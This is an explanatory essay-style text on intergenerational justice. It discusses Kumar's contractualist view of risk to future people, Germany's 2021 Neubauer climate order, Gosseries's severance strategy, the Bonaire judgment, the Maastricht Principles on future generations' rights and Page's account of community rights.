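We could not act on Scanlon's theory if we had to know everybody's particular wishes, so he relies on what people in a given position typically have reason to want, such as not being injured. Kumar calls such a position a standpoint, or a type of person. For example, we can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing either of their names.

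Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, applies this to Parfit's Risky Policy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Choosing the policy is permissible only if a general principle allows people to create such risks for such benefits.
2. The principle affects people in different positions, including those who gain a little now and those who will live near the waste.
3. People in the second position have a strong reason to object to the risk of an early death, even after we allow for the chance that it will not happen.
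4. People in the first position have only a weak objection to a principle that forbids the policy, because they would lose only a slightly higher standard of living.
5. So people in the second position can reasonably reject the principle that allows the policy, and choosing it is wrong.
6. Whoever later lives near the waste fills the second position, so the choice wrongs that particular person.

Step 6 makes this a directed duty. On Kumar's view, we wrong particular people rather than a position, and we wrong them because they fit a general description. This is just as true of people alive today.

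The argument does not require anyone to suffer harm. In Kumar's comparison, a driver speeds past a parent who is teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The driver misses them both, but still wrongs them by putting them at risk. Kumar thinks the Risky Policy likewise wrongs later people, even if the earthquake never comes.

Like Partridge, he wants the duty to be directed because directed duties usually take priority over undirected ones. If we owe duties to living workers but have only undirected duties about the future, the workers' jobs may seem to come before the safety of people who will live later.

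Kumar replies to the waiver objection that what we owe people does not depend on how they later feel about what we did. Even if Nadia cannot wholly regret the government's decision, she can blame the government for caring too little about the interests of whoever would live in the valley. Kumar accepts that her blame would be less personal than usual, because the government showed no attitude towards her in particular.

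### Whether Nadia has the objection

Martin argues that Kumar's proposal does not fit contractualism, and distinguishes two ways of reading it.

On one reading, the objection belongs to the position of "the person at the well". The person in that position does worse under the leaky policy, because a safer policy would have put somebody healthier there. Martin replies that only people have reasons. Descriptions such as "employee" help us guess somebody's reasons, but if a particular employee has different reasons, we should go by hers. We already know that the leaky policy did not make Nadia worse off than she would otherwise have been. If we ignored this because of the position she fills, we would be respecting a type of person instead of Nadia.

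On the other reading, the objection belongs to Nadia, but it is about how people in her position fare. Martin thinks this conflicts with Scanlon's requirement that people object on their own behalf. In Scanlon's example, I can object to a theme park in the Grand Canyon because I would lose the chance to enjoy the landscape, but not because the canyon is valuable in itself. If Nadia complains that someone else would have been healthy in her place, she is complaining about what happened to the position, not about anything she lost. Parfit made a similar point when he called such a type a "general person" and described it as "a vast group of possible individuals".

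Martin supports this with a medical example. A health service can fund either an expensive treatment for a painful disease or a cheaper one that works less well, and each patient responds to only one of the two. If the service funds the cheaper treatment, it would be strange for a patient who responds only to that treatment to complain that patients in general would have done better with the other one.

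If nobody knows which patients will respond to which treatment, though, it makes sense to think about patients in general, because any actual patient might, for all we know, need the better treatment. Martin denies that this helps Nadia. Each energy policy leads to different people, so there is no one who, for all we know, might live under either policy. Martin concludes that general descriptions can be a proper way to deal with ignorance about people without being a proper way to deal with the fact that who exists depends on the policy chosen.

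Kumar would answer that claims about risk are always general. He imagines a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy baby. Kumar says they still put their child at risk, given what they knew at the time, and were merely lucky.

This shows that risk depends on the evidence available when people choose. But if the couple had waited six months, they would have had a different child. Anyone who doubts that the government put Nadia at risk will therefore also doubt that the couple put this baby at risk, so the example does not settle whether the government put her at risk.

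Kumar also cannot defend his broad description by saying that planners lack information about Nadia. They do not know her name, but they can predict that whoever drinks from the well will owe their existence to the chosen policy, as surely as they can predict that this person will need water. He needs another reason to leave the policy's role in her existence out of the description.

### Existence and a fixed limit

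Existing may not be an interest that can count for or against a policy. *Kumar's Strengthened Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (2018), a Leiden University thesis, describes the dispute. Corey Katz argues that people whose lives are worth living cannot reject the principle that led to their existence, because they have too much reason to welcome it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Rivka Weinberg reply that a person must exist to have interests, so existing is neither good nor bad for that person.

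Finneron-Burns developed her contractualist approach in *What We Owe to Future People* (2024). According to Martin, she supports Kumar's view there and argues that people cannot object to a principle on the ground that it would prevent them from existing. This answers Katz, because the government cannot present Nadia's existence as a benefit that makes up for her cancer.

Martin finds her argument about existence convincing but does not think it saves Kumar's position. Even if existence is not a benefit, the leaky policy has not made Nadia worse off than she would have been without it.

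A defender of role-based claims can reply that Nadia's objection doesn't need the comparison. The Yucca Mountain rules set a limit of 15 millirems for the first 10,000 years, whatever dose another design would have produced. Nadia can object on her own behalf that her water gives her 200 times that amount and will kill her, without mentioning anybody who might have lived there instead.

Kumar suggests something like this. On his account, the reason to object to a burden does not depend on a comparison with another life. We compare only when we ask whether a different principle would impose an equally heavy burden on anyone. Scanlon leans the same way. He considers people who live in very bad conditions because of a policy without which they would not have existed, and says it is not obvious to him that they have no objection, though he admits that he has no worked-out view.

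Martin's argument does not cover this version, and Martin thinks it deserves further study. But like threshold harm, it gives no claim to someone who receives 14 millirems a year, just within the limit.

But contractualism also lets us weigh Nadia's claim against other people's reasons, which helps with Parfit's Sarah and Clare. A simple rule against creating people who will die at forty would condemn both the community in Risky Policy and Sarah, who cannot have a longer-lived child. On Kumar's approach, Sarah has a strong objection to this rule because it would stop her from ever having a child, while the community would lose only a little comfort.

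Clare, who could have a longer-lived child by waiting, is a harder case. Parfit objected to her choice because of that other child. A contractualist can say instead that Clare wrongs the child she has, because she had so little reason not to wait. On this view, Clare's child has a complaint and Sarah's has none, although both have the same life. This will be hard to accept for people who think that whether a mother wrongs her child depends on what she does to the child, but not for those who think it depends on whether she can justify her choice.

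Kumar's approach also has to deal with the possibility that nobody ever fills the position. If Amargosa Valley stays empty for the next million years, no one will drink from the well. Kumar holds that choosing a risky policy would still be wrong in that case, though it would wrong no one. The government would have had a duty that never had a rights-holder, and it could not have known this when it had to act. For Kumar, future rights-holders explain why the duty matters and who may complain if the government breaks it, but the duty binds the government whether or not they ever exist.

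## Germany's climate order of 2021: a duty that gives future people no rights

Since 1994, Article 20a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility toward future generations". This duty binds the state without giving anyone a matching right. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) shows how such a duty can matter in a lawsuit against a government. Lawyers usually call the case *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants.

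### The complaints and the carbon budget

The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030, and set yearly limits for each sector of the economy until then. Its long-term goal was climate neutrality by 2050. The Act set no limits for the years after 2030 but required the government to set them in 2025.

Four sets of complainants challenged the Act. They included 30 people living in Germany, many of them children, and 15 people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. Two environmental associations joined as self-described "advocates of nature". The complainants argued that the Act allowed far too much carbon dioxide (CO2) to limit global warming to 1.5°C, and that this endangered their health, property and future freedom.

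The Court assessed the Act using a carbon budget, the total amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, which advises the government, had calculated a national budget from 2020 onwards. It aimed for a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population. The Court then compared this budget with the emissions allowed by the Act:

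| | Billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Germany's CO2 budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
| Greenhouse gases allowed by the Act up to 2030 | about 7 |
| Part of those gases that is CO2 (88%) | about 6.2 |
| CO2 budget left after 2030 | about 0.5 |

The remainder would last less than about a year at the emission levels expected for 2031. The calculation leaves out international flights and shipping.

But the budget is uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to CO2 could raise or lower the global budget by 400 billion tonnes. With a 1.1% share, that alone could put Germany's budget anywhere between 2.3 and 11.1 billion tonnes.

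### What the living complainants won

The Federal Constitutional Court considered three constitutional duties, with different results:

| Duty | Whose rights match it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To protect life, health and property from climate change | People already alive in Germany | No breach |
| To protect the natural foundations of life (Article 20a) | Nobody's | No breach |
| To spread limits on freedom fairly over time | The complainants living in Germany | Breach |

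The first claim failed because the Bundestag, the German parliament, has wide discretion over how to protect people. The Court would have found a breach only if the state had done nothing, or if its measures were plainly unsuitable or fell far short. It thought measures such as adapting cities to heat might still protect people's health in Germany if the world warmed by 2°C.

The Court found no breach of Article 20a because the carbon budget was too uncertain to serve as an exact limit. The emissions the Act allowed up to 2030 would nearly use up the budget of 6.7 billion tonnes but not exceed it.

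The complainants won on the third claim. The Court's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost everything people do causes some CO2 emissions, so limits on emissions are also limits on freedom.
2. CO2 is practically impossible to remove from the atmosphere at present, so every tonne emitted now leaves less for later.
3. Article 20a requires Germany to become climate-neutral, so the state will have to impose stricter limits as the budget runs out.
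4. By allowing high emissions until 2030, the Act therefore already affects how severely the state will restrict the complainants after 2030.
5. The state has to keep such restrictions proportionate. One generation may not use up most of the budget with little effort and leave drastic cuts to the next.
6. The Act did not plan far enough beyond 2030 to reduce this risk, so it violated the complainants' fundamental rights.

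The Court left the 55% target in force and gave the Bundestag until the end of 2022 to regulate emissions after 2030.

The winning argument is about the burdens that climate policy will place on the complainants, not the damage that climate change will do to them. Although the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal were more exposed to floods and storms than anyone in Germany, they could not use this argument because German emission limits will never apply to them. The Court left open whether Germany had a duty to protect their lives and health, but held that Germany had not breached any such duty.

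### What Article 20a contributed

The complainants had not claimed to represent future generations. The Federal Constitutional Court said that future generations "do not yet carry any fundamental rights in the present", whether as a whole or as individuals not yet born. The state's duty to protect their lives and health therefore has a "solely objective dimension". In German constitutional law, an *objective* duty binds the state without giving anyone a right to its performance, so it closely resembles an undirected duty.

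Article 20a works in the same way, but the Court held that it is binding law that judges can apply. It reasoned that elected politicians think in terms of election cycles and that the people whom climate change will affect most have no say in today's politics. Article 20a limits what a majority may decide, partly to protect those people.

The duty mattered in two ways even though the Court found no breach of it. First, step 3 depends on it, because without a duty to become climate-neutral, later governments would not have to restrict anyone's emissions, and the complainants would have had no loss of freedom to fear. Second, any law that interferes with a fundamental right must be compatible with Article 20a, so someone who can show an interference with their own rights can also ask the Court to check whether the state is fulfilling its undirected duty.

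The associations could not bring a complaint because they could show no such interference. The Court acknowledged that Article 20a would obviously have more impact if people could sue on it directly, but said that the Basic Law did not provide for this. A constitution could let somebody enforce an undirected duty, as an attorney general enforces a charitable trust in some countries, but the associations lost because German law had not authorized anyone to enforce this one.

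The Court was also stricter about the complainants' freedom than about Article 20a. Because the budget was uncertain, the Court did not find that the Act neglected the natural foundations of life. It still found that the Act neglected freedom, because there it required the Bundestag to contain a serious risk even if nobody could be sure that the harm would happen. This arguably gave people already alive better protection than people not yet born, but in this case the remedy helps both, since people born in 2040 will also benefit from an early plan for the years after 2030.

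The interests of living complainants and future people will not always coincide. A complainant who was 10 in 2021 will be 89 in 2100, so the argument from freedom can cover most of this century. If today's emissions will flood a German town in 2474, only Article 20a and the objective duty to protect life can be grounds for limiting them. Some philosophers think that duties to overlapping generations can extend beyond the lifetimes of people now alive, and Wales's future generations law illustrates this approach.

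### Changes to the law since 2021

The Bundestag amended the Act within months. The new version required cuts of 65% by 2030 and 88% by 2040, and brought climate neutrality forward to 2045. A later amendment dropped the binding targets for individual sectors. According to the Forum Recht Foundation's *On the Role of Courts in Climate Protection* (2026), more than 54,000 people have joined a new constitutional complaint against the amended Act, and in February 2026 the Court had not yet decided it.

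In January 2026 the Federal Administrative Court ordered the government to expand its climate programme so that Germany would meet its targets. Remo Klinger, a lawyer who had represented complainants in 2021, brought the case for the environmental organisation Deutsche Umwelthilfe. An association can therefore enforce some of Germany's climate law in the administrative courts, although it cannot bring a constitutional complaint about Article 20a.

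The people who brought the 2021 case are not satisfied. At a discussion held by the Forum Recht Foundation, Marissa Reiserer of Greenpeace said she could not yet imagine the authorities rejecting a motorway for the sake of the climate. If she is right, the duty has influenced the Bundestag's targets more than it has influenced particular decisions.

### No rights-holder yet, or nobody wronged

Suppose that Mia was 12 and living in Germany when the Court made its order, and that Emil will be born there in 2070. Neither of the two difficulties about future people arises for Mia. The Court could find out who she was, and her existence did not depend on what the Bundestag did next. If the 2019 Act leads to harsh restrictions when she is 35, she will be worse off than she would otherwise have been.

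Both difficulties arise for Emil. Nobody in 2021 knew who he would be, and a stricter Act would almost certainly have led to other people being born instead. An undirected duty avoids both difficulties, because the Bundestag can have a duty to keep Germany habitable without owing it to Emil or anybody else.

But a duty may lack a rights-holder in two senses. It may lack one only for now, like the manufacturer's duty in Campos's baby-food example, where the babies who may one day complain have not yet been conceived. Or it may be a duty whose breach never wrongs anyone, such as, on the usual view, a rich person's duty to give to charity.

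The Court's statement that future people do not "yet" have fundamental rights establishes only the first of these. Emil will have fundamental rights once he is born, as Meyer's account of future people's rights would predict. The order does not settle whether the 2019 Act could turn out to have violated those rights. The judges did not need to decide this, but they reasoned that such matters should not be left until later, because a complaint may be futile once the damage is irreversible.

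Whether Emil is ever wronged therefore depends on the arguments about Rosa, who has too little water, and Nadia, who drinks from the contaminated well. If he lacks something that everyone needs, he may have a complaint based on threshold harm or on his position. If he has enough of everything but can travel and build much less than Mia's parents could, because they used up the carbon budget, a minimum gives him no complaint. Article 20a still applies, because the Court held that it covers how the state spreads environmental burdens between generations, and that later people who want to go on preserving nature should not be forced into "radical abstinence". So the objective duty covers more than an argument from basic interests would.

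Emil could expect an apology or help from the Bundestag's successors only if the Bundestag had wronged him. But the waiver objection fails against an undirected duty, because Emil cannot release the state from a duty it never owed him, even if he is glad that the policy led to his birth.

Partridge and Kumar worry that undirected duties usually give way when they conflict with what we owe to particular people. The German order is a partial counterexample. Article 20a does not take absolute precedence, and the state must balance it against fundamental rights. But the Court held that the duty gains weight as climate change gets worse, and that the state could justify exceeding the temperature limit only under strict conditions, for example to protect fundamental rights. The order shows that a constitution can give an undirected duty a lot of weight, but it doesn't settle whether the duty deserves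 that much weight in ethics.

### Injustice without harm

If justice is about what people owe each other, calling the Bundestag's conduct *unjust*, and not just wrong, raises a further problem. Gosseries's severance strategy is an answer to it. According to Weinbrenner's review *Axel Gosseries* (2024), this is one of three strategies in Gosseries's book *What Is Intergenerational Justice?*. The other two are defining harm relative to a norm, such as a minimum, and appealing to the overlap between generations.

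The severance strategy accepts that a policy like Depletion may leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. To conclude from this that the policy is just, we would have to assume that every injustice harms somebody, and Gosseries rejects that assumption. Many theories define justice by how people's shares compare with each other, and we can compare two generations' shares without asking how anyone would have fared under another policy.

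In the Depletion case, people alive when the community chose have 73 points and Ana has 40. They all exist in the same history, so the non-identity problem does not prevent us from comparing their points.

The Court's reasoning about proportionality has a similar form. The Court compared how much of the carbon budget one generation would use with how much of the effort it would leave to the next. It applied this comparison to people already alive, but the comparison would work just as well if everyone in the second generation were still unborn.

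Severance does not determine which distributions are unjust, however. Weinbrenner describes Gosseries as closest to a view that gives priority to the worst-off people, though he prefers a less strict version of it. Under the strict version, the community in the Depletion case should conserve, because the worst-off people have 70 points under Conservation and 40 under Depletion. Now suppose that Depletion would leave later people with 85 points instead of 40, a case called Lesser Depletion. The worst-off people are then those alive today, who have 70 points under Conservation and 73 under Depletion. Under the strict version, the community should now deplete, although later people would have had 90 points under Conservation. Anyone who thinks that Lesser Depletion is unjust needs a different principle of distribution as well as the severance strategy.

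In *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap*, Gheaus and Meijers (2025) argue that severance has a "high theoretical cost", though they allow that there may be reason to accept it. They find arguments from overlapping generations more promising, partly because these reduce the need for impersonal considerations in theories of justice.

If a court denies a prisoner a fair trial, it does the prisoner an injustice, and the prisoner can demand a retrial. If Depletion is unjust but wrongs nobody, no one has a comparable complaint. It is then unclear what calling the policy unjust adds to saying that it had a bad result. On Steiner and Vallentyne's usage, the policy would not even count as an injustice.

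A defender of severance could reply that an injustice need not harm its victim. If an official throws away Jan's ballot and Jan's candidate wins anyway, Jan is no worse off, but the official has treated him unjustly. This example does not show that there can be injustice without a victim, because Jan is still a victim.

Perhaps Ana is a victim in the same way, because she has less than her fair share. Severance would then be much less objectionable, since it would separate injustice from harm but not from its victims. But the official could have counted Jan's ballot, whereas the community could not have given Ana a fair share, because conserving would have given a larger share to Ben instead. Ana is a victim only if an unfairly small share wrongs the person who has it even when no earlier choice could have given that person more.

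Someone who finds this implausible can still use severance, but has to accept injustice without victims. Egalitarians who think inequality is unjust even when reducing it would benefit nobody already accept something similar, so they will find this easier to accept. Another option is to widen the concept of harm to cover Ana, but Gosseries argues against making harm impersonal. He prefers to keep harm tied to what happens to particular people and to make justice independent of it.

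### State duties instead of future people's rights

The constitutional lawyer Luísa Pinto e Netto, in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* (2026), thinks the German Court was right to protect future people through duties rather than rights. She argues against the claim that future generations already have fundamental rights that judges could weigh against those of living people.

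Her first objection is that nobody knows who counts as a future generation. Some documents include today's children, and others include only people not yet born. Babies are born every second, so people constantly leave the latter group. She cites a survey in which experts on the future gave answers ranging from young people alive today to people living several centuries from now.

Next, she argues that judges could not work with such rights. To resolve a conflict between two rights, a court has to know who holds them, what they cover and how much is at stake. If every future generation already had the full range of rights, almost any law would put some generation's rights at risk, and the rights of people in 2050 might conflict with those of people in 2150.

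She also thinks the rights are unnecessary. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy analyses a right as a relation between a holder, a party with a duty, and what that party must do. A constitutional norm can also bind the state without a holder. Pinto e Netto thinks constitutions protect the future in this way. They are meant to last, so the state has to preserve the conditions that will let future people enjoy rights once they are born. She cites research by Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, who found that constitutions mentioning future generations usually impose duties on the state and do not grant rights.

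Finally, she fears that talk of future people's rights may make climate change look like a problem for later and hide inequality among people of the same generation. She asks how much unborn children in Sweden and in Guinea have in common.

Pinto e Netto's objection that we know too little about future people is weaker against duties based on basic interests than against the Maastricht Principles, which ascribe a wide range of human rights to future generations. She emphasises that we cannot know whether future people will be rich or poor, or what kind of politics they will want, but we can predict that they will need water without knowing either. She also allows that some predictions about future people as a group are highly probable, such as that they will exist and that the planet will be warmer.

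A government with duties to people in both 2050 and 2150 must still choose between them when their interests conflict, whether or not it calls those interests rights. The German Court dealt with this by giving the Bundestag wide discretion, which is also why it found no breach of Article 20a. Judges who applied Article 20a more aggressively would face a different objection. Pinto e Netto reports the legal scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's argument that objective principles let constitutional judges review almost every area of law, at the expense of an elected parliament.

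Her case against present rights also doesn't refute Meyer's position, since she accepts that future people will have rights when they exist and denies only that a court can treat those rights as already in force. In *Transforming the Rule of Law*, Sulyok describes the case law in terms more favourable to future people, arguing that courts increasingly hold states to account for arbitrarily undermining future people's vital environmental interests. But a court can do this without saying that these people already have rights.

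### The Bonaire judgment

Pinto e Netto finds further support in a Dutch judgment about Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. On 28 January 2026, the District Court of The Hague found that the Dutch state had done too little to protect the island's inhabitants from climate change. According to Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026), the court held that the state had violated their right to private and family life and the ban on discrimination, both in the European Convention on Human Rights. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) explains that the state discriminated by failing to take sufficient and timely measures to adapt the island to climate change.

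The court ordered the state to write emission targets for the whole economy into law, including interim targets up to 2050, and to draw up and carry out an adaptation plan covering Bonaire by 2030. It did not say how large the emission cuts should be.

In a commentary, *The Struggle is Now* (2026), Netto stresses that the ruling relies on the human rights of people alive today, on equality, and on decades of insufficient state action. In her article, Pinto e Netto adds that the court declined to recognise future generations as rights-holders. She reads the Dutch Supreme Court's 2019 *Urgenda* judgment similarly. The judges in that case relied on the danger to "the current generation of citizens", although some scholars cite the judgment as a victory for future generations' rights.

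Greenpeace won the Bonaire case, not the inhabitants whose rights the state had violated. Dialogue Earth reported that in September 2024 the court rejected the individual residents' claims but let Greenpeace's claim as an organisation go ahead. Greenpeace has no family life of its own for the state to protect, so the party that enforces a duty need not be the party to whom the state owes it. In the German case, by contrast, people could sue over their own rights but the associations could not sue.

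The Dutch case is therefore weak evidence about undirected duties, because the state owed its duty to people who already lived on the island. But it does show that future people's inability to sue is a poor reason to deny that they can be wronged. The residents could not bring the case themselves, but the court still found that the state had violated their rights.

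## The Maastricht Principles: human rights for people who cannot yet be named

The German judges held in 2021 that people not yet born have no fundamental rights. A group of human rights experts took the opposite view in the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023). Sandra Liebenberg, a law professor at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, drafted the principles with six colleagues, and experts from every region of the world adopted them in Maastricht, the Netherlands, on 3 February 2023. The signatories included current and former members of UN human rights committees and special rapporteurs, who are independent experts reporting to the UN Human Rights Council.

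The Principles are not a treaty and do not bind states. Experts wrote similar texts on economic and social rights in 1986, 1997 and 2011, and such texts matter mainly when judges or UN bodies rely on them to interpret treaties. Liebenberg's group wrote that it was both clarifying and developing existing law. Nolan (2024) writes in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* that the UN special rapporteur on climate change found the Principles useful but thought they might be "more prescriptive than clarificatory". Anyone who cites a particular principle as current law therefore needs separate evidence that states have accepted it.

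### Which rights, and when people have them

The Maastricht Principles define future generations as those that have not come into existence yet but "will exist" one day and inherit the Earth. This excludes living children, but the Principles call for governments to give children's views special weight because children are closest in time to the people still to come.

Under the Maastricht Principles, future generations are entitled to every human right that living people have. These include rights to water, food, housing and sanitation, which closely match basic interests, as well as political rights and rights to development, self-determination and peace. States must not act in ways that they know, or should know, will seriously endanger these rights. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to take the action.

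Pumping freely from the county's shrinking aquifer would violate later residents' right to water. But the Maastricht Principles also list the unsustainable depletion of natural resources as a violation in itself, so the county might violate later people's rights even if everyone in 2176 had far more than 50 litres a day.

The Maastricht Principles also count it as discrimination to discount the effects of present conduct on future people's lives and rights. Economists often give later costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a million dollars' worth of damage in 100 years counts as about $52,000 today. They do this partly on the guess that later people will be richer and so miss the money less. That reason is much weaker when the loss is somebody's life or health, so the objection to discounting is most convincing there.

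Their main legal argument is that no human rights treaty limits its protection to people living now. This is true, but it doesn't show that people born in 2180 have rights today. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that all human beings are *born* free and equal, which fits Meyer's view that people will have rights once they exist.

The Principles are compatible with that view too. They describe all human beings, "in the past, present and future", as entitled to the full and equal enjoyment of human rights. The dead can no longer enjoy their rights, so the natural reading is that people are entitled to them during their own lifetimes, which even Netto accepts. But the Principles also support something close to the present rights that she rejects, since they call for states to let representatives of future generations go to court before the damage happens.

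### Mumbai in 2180

Liebenberg and seven co-authors defended the Principles in a commentary of about 250 pages, Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues' *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2025). Their argument for duties to unidentified people, which they take from the legal scholar Fons Coomans and his co-authors, runs as follows:

1. We cannot identify the particular people who will be alive in the future.
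2. We can still specify classes of them, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180.
3. Suppose we can reasonably foresee that members of such a class will go without something to which they have a fundamental right unless we refrain from certain conduct.
4. Then we owe them human rights obligations now.

Basson and colleagues write that the conclusion "follows logically". They cite Parfit's discussion of the non-identity problem in support of step 1, but that problem would remain even if we could identify everyone. Step 2 addresses our ignorance of who future people will be, but not the difficulty that our choices help determine who they will be.

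Suppose that in 2030 a company buries drums of solvent under a suburb of Mumbai, and the drums affect nobody until they poison a well in 2180. Asha drinks from the well and falls ill. Without the drums, she would still have been born and would have had clean water, so the class argument covers her. The company could have known that somebody would probably drink there without knowing who it would be.

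Suppose that in 2030 the Indian government chooses an energy policy that changes where millions of people work and whom they marry, and that by 2180 the rising sea has spoiled the city's groundwater. Step 3 is still true if "the residents" means whoever lives there, because under another policy the residents would have had clean water. But Asha would not have had it, because she would never have been born. The class argument gives no reason to think that the government owed the other policy to *her*.

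The reference to people who "will exist" in the Principles' definition also does not identify a rights-holder until the government has chosen its energy policy. Asha belongs to the future generations of Mumbai under the policy the government chooses, but under the other policy she never exists and different people take her place.

The rights themselves help more than the definition. A right to safe water sets a minimum, like the threshold in Rosa's case, so Asha can fall below it however she came to exist. For example, a child born in a refugee camp might not exist if a war had not brought her parents together, but the people who run the camp must still give her clean water.

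Unlike the camp's managers, who can help the child after she is born, the government of 2030 cannot help Asha. As with Rosa, holding it responsible depends on Meyer's claim that we can wrong people by making it foreseeable that their rights will go unmet. With that claim, the argument works for water, food and a habitable place. It does not extend easily to the right to "equal enjoyment" or to the ban on depleting resources, because a well-fed person who has fewer resources than her grandparents had is not below any minimum. Defending these parts of the Principles requires a theory of fair shares between generations, such as Gosseries's.

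### Rights held by a community

The Maastricht Principles count groups and peoples, as well as individuals, among future generations. International law already gives rights to some groups. Peoples have a right to self-determination, and Basson and colleagues point out that national, ethnic, racial and religious groups have a right not to be destroyed by measures that prevent births. A community that exists today might also hold a right about the future, and then it would not seem to matter that we don't know who its future members will be, or that their existence depends on choices made now.

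*Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change* (Page 1999) develops this idea with a case called the Displaced Islanders. Towards the end of this century, the elders of a Pacific island state meet to assess what climate change has done to their community. The sea has covered part of the island, erosion has ruined much of the farming, and most of the population has left. Those who remain have given up many of their ancestors' practices, and the elders agree that the community is close to collapse.

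No islander alive at that meeting would have existed if earlier generations had cut their emissions. But Page argues that the community would still have existed and would have been better off, so it has suffered ordinary counterfactual harm. Page thinks this argument can also rescue theories that the non-identity problem undermines. The political philosopher Brian Barry held that people who use up resources must compensate later generations enough to leave them no worse off than they would have been without the depletion. That comparison fails for individuals who owe their existence to the depletion, but it still makes sense for a community that would have existed anyway.

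The proposal depends on the community remaining the same when a policy changes who all its members are, which seems plausible. An orchestra can remain the same orchestra after all its founding members have died, because new players keep joining those already there. An island community continues in a similar way through its language, institutions and land. Both of its possible futures also begin from the same community at the time of the choice, much as one girl could grow up to be a doctor or a farmer.

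The residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180 are a class of people who fit a description on a certain date, like everyone born on a Tuesday, rather than a community in this sense. If different people fit the description, there is no continuing entity that could have fared better or worse. The city of Mumbai has a past and a government, so it is a better candidate for a right than the class of its residents in 2180. Basson and colleagues move between classes and communities without distinguishing them.

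The two can also differ if people leave. If flooding empties Mumbai by 2180, the class of its residents will have no members who could have a complaint. The descendants of today's residents will still exist elsewhere, and if they have kept some common life, they may have a complaint about losing the city.

Page acknowledges that a policy may create the community as well as its members, and calls this the extended non-identity problem. Suppose a government dams a river and founds a new town beside the reservoir, which silts up after three centuries and leaves the town without water. The town can't complain that it would have been better off without the dam, because it would not have existed. Page replies that such cases will be much rarer for communities than for individuals, since nations typically last many times longer than their members. He is probably right about the next century or two.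 Over five centuries, communities often merge, split or lose their language, and it may be unclear whether any community of 2474 is one that exists now.

A community's interests are also unclear. Page draws on a dispute between the Canadian philosophers Will Kymlicka and Charles Taylor. Kymlicka thinks a culture matters because individuals need it to make meaningful choices, while Taylor thinks people reasonably want their culture to survive through indefinite future generations, for reasons beyond their own welfare. Page sides with Taylor and holds that communities deserve respect in their own right. But if a community's interest is in surviving, it does not cover everything its members need. For example, Mumbai could flourish for centuries while a quarter of its people drank unsafe water.

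One could instead say that a community is harmed whenever its members live badly. The harm would be that the people who exist do worse than other people would have done in their place. This comes close to Parfit's impersonal principle Q, applied to one community at a time. It would explain why the government should protect the groundwater, but Asha would still have no complaint of her own.

Page also suggests that contractualists could allow groups to object to principles. Scanlon limits morality's scope to beings for whom things can go better or worse and who have a point of view, meaning there is something it is like to be them. Page sees no insurmountable obstacle to groups meeting both conditions. It is fairly easy to accept that an island community meets the first, but harder to accept that it meets the second, because having a point of view seems to require experience, and only the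 individual islanders have experiences.

Saulino (2025), in *Future Generations' Rights in the Context of Climate Change*, argues that treating future generations' rights as collective better answers the non-existence and non-identity objections. Collective rights do answer both if they belong to a community that already exists. But if they belong to "future generations" as a whole, their holder does not yet exist, so the non-existence objection still applies.

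A real case resembles Page's example, though the decision did not go as far as his conclusion. In 2022, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated the rights of Indigenous people on four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait by failing to protect them from the sea in time. Part of the harm was the threat to their ability to pass their culture on to later generations. The right to culture belonged to the living islanders as members of a minority, as Kymlicka's view would suggest, not to the community or its unborn members.

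### Where the present ends

Courts and lawyers often use "future generations" for people who are already alive. Nolan found that most constitutions and courts fail to define the term. In South Korea, young people who challenged the country's climate law described themselves as "the future generation". Colombia's Supreme Court treated the children who sued over the destruction of the Amazon in 2018 as members of future generations, without explaining why. A court in Ontario used the term more carefully, for people who do not yet exist, and then allowed young claimants to represent them.

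The legal scholar John Knox proposes defining a future generation as everyone alive in a certain year, such as 2100, which would include many people already born. A baby born in 2026 will be 74 then, and no climate policy chosen now can change who that baby is. Knox's definition makes duties to a future generation easier to defend, but only because it includes people for whom the difficult questions about identity do not arise.

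Nolan is mainly concerned that vague definitions hide conflicts between children and people not yet born. Suppose a coastal city can build a cheap sea wall that will last until 2100, or spend far more on moving inland. The wall may be better for a child who is 10 now but worse for people born in 2120. A court that treats the child as a representative of future generations may never notice this conflict.

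In *Against future generations*, the international lawyer Stephen Humphreys also cites vagueness in arguing against the whole idea. He argues that talk of future generations blurs important boundaries and lets people abandon urgent responsibilities to those alive today while claiming to accept responsibility for an abstract future. As Nolan reports, he adds that our living children are not future people, and that actual future people are constantly becoming present ones.

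Peter Lawrence, who works on international law and future generations, replied that people also constantly enter and leave the category of children, yet children still have rights as a group. This answers the complaint about moving boundaries. But everyone who enters the category of children already exists, so the comparison does not show that people can have rights before they exist.

Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, one of the drafters of the Principles, also replied to Humphreys, with Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla. *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023) argues that Humphreys overlooks much of the discussion, including Indigenous law and environmental court cases, and that the idea of future generations can help reshape international law around justice and solidarity.

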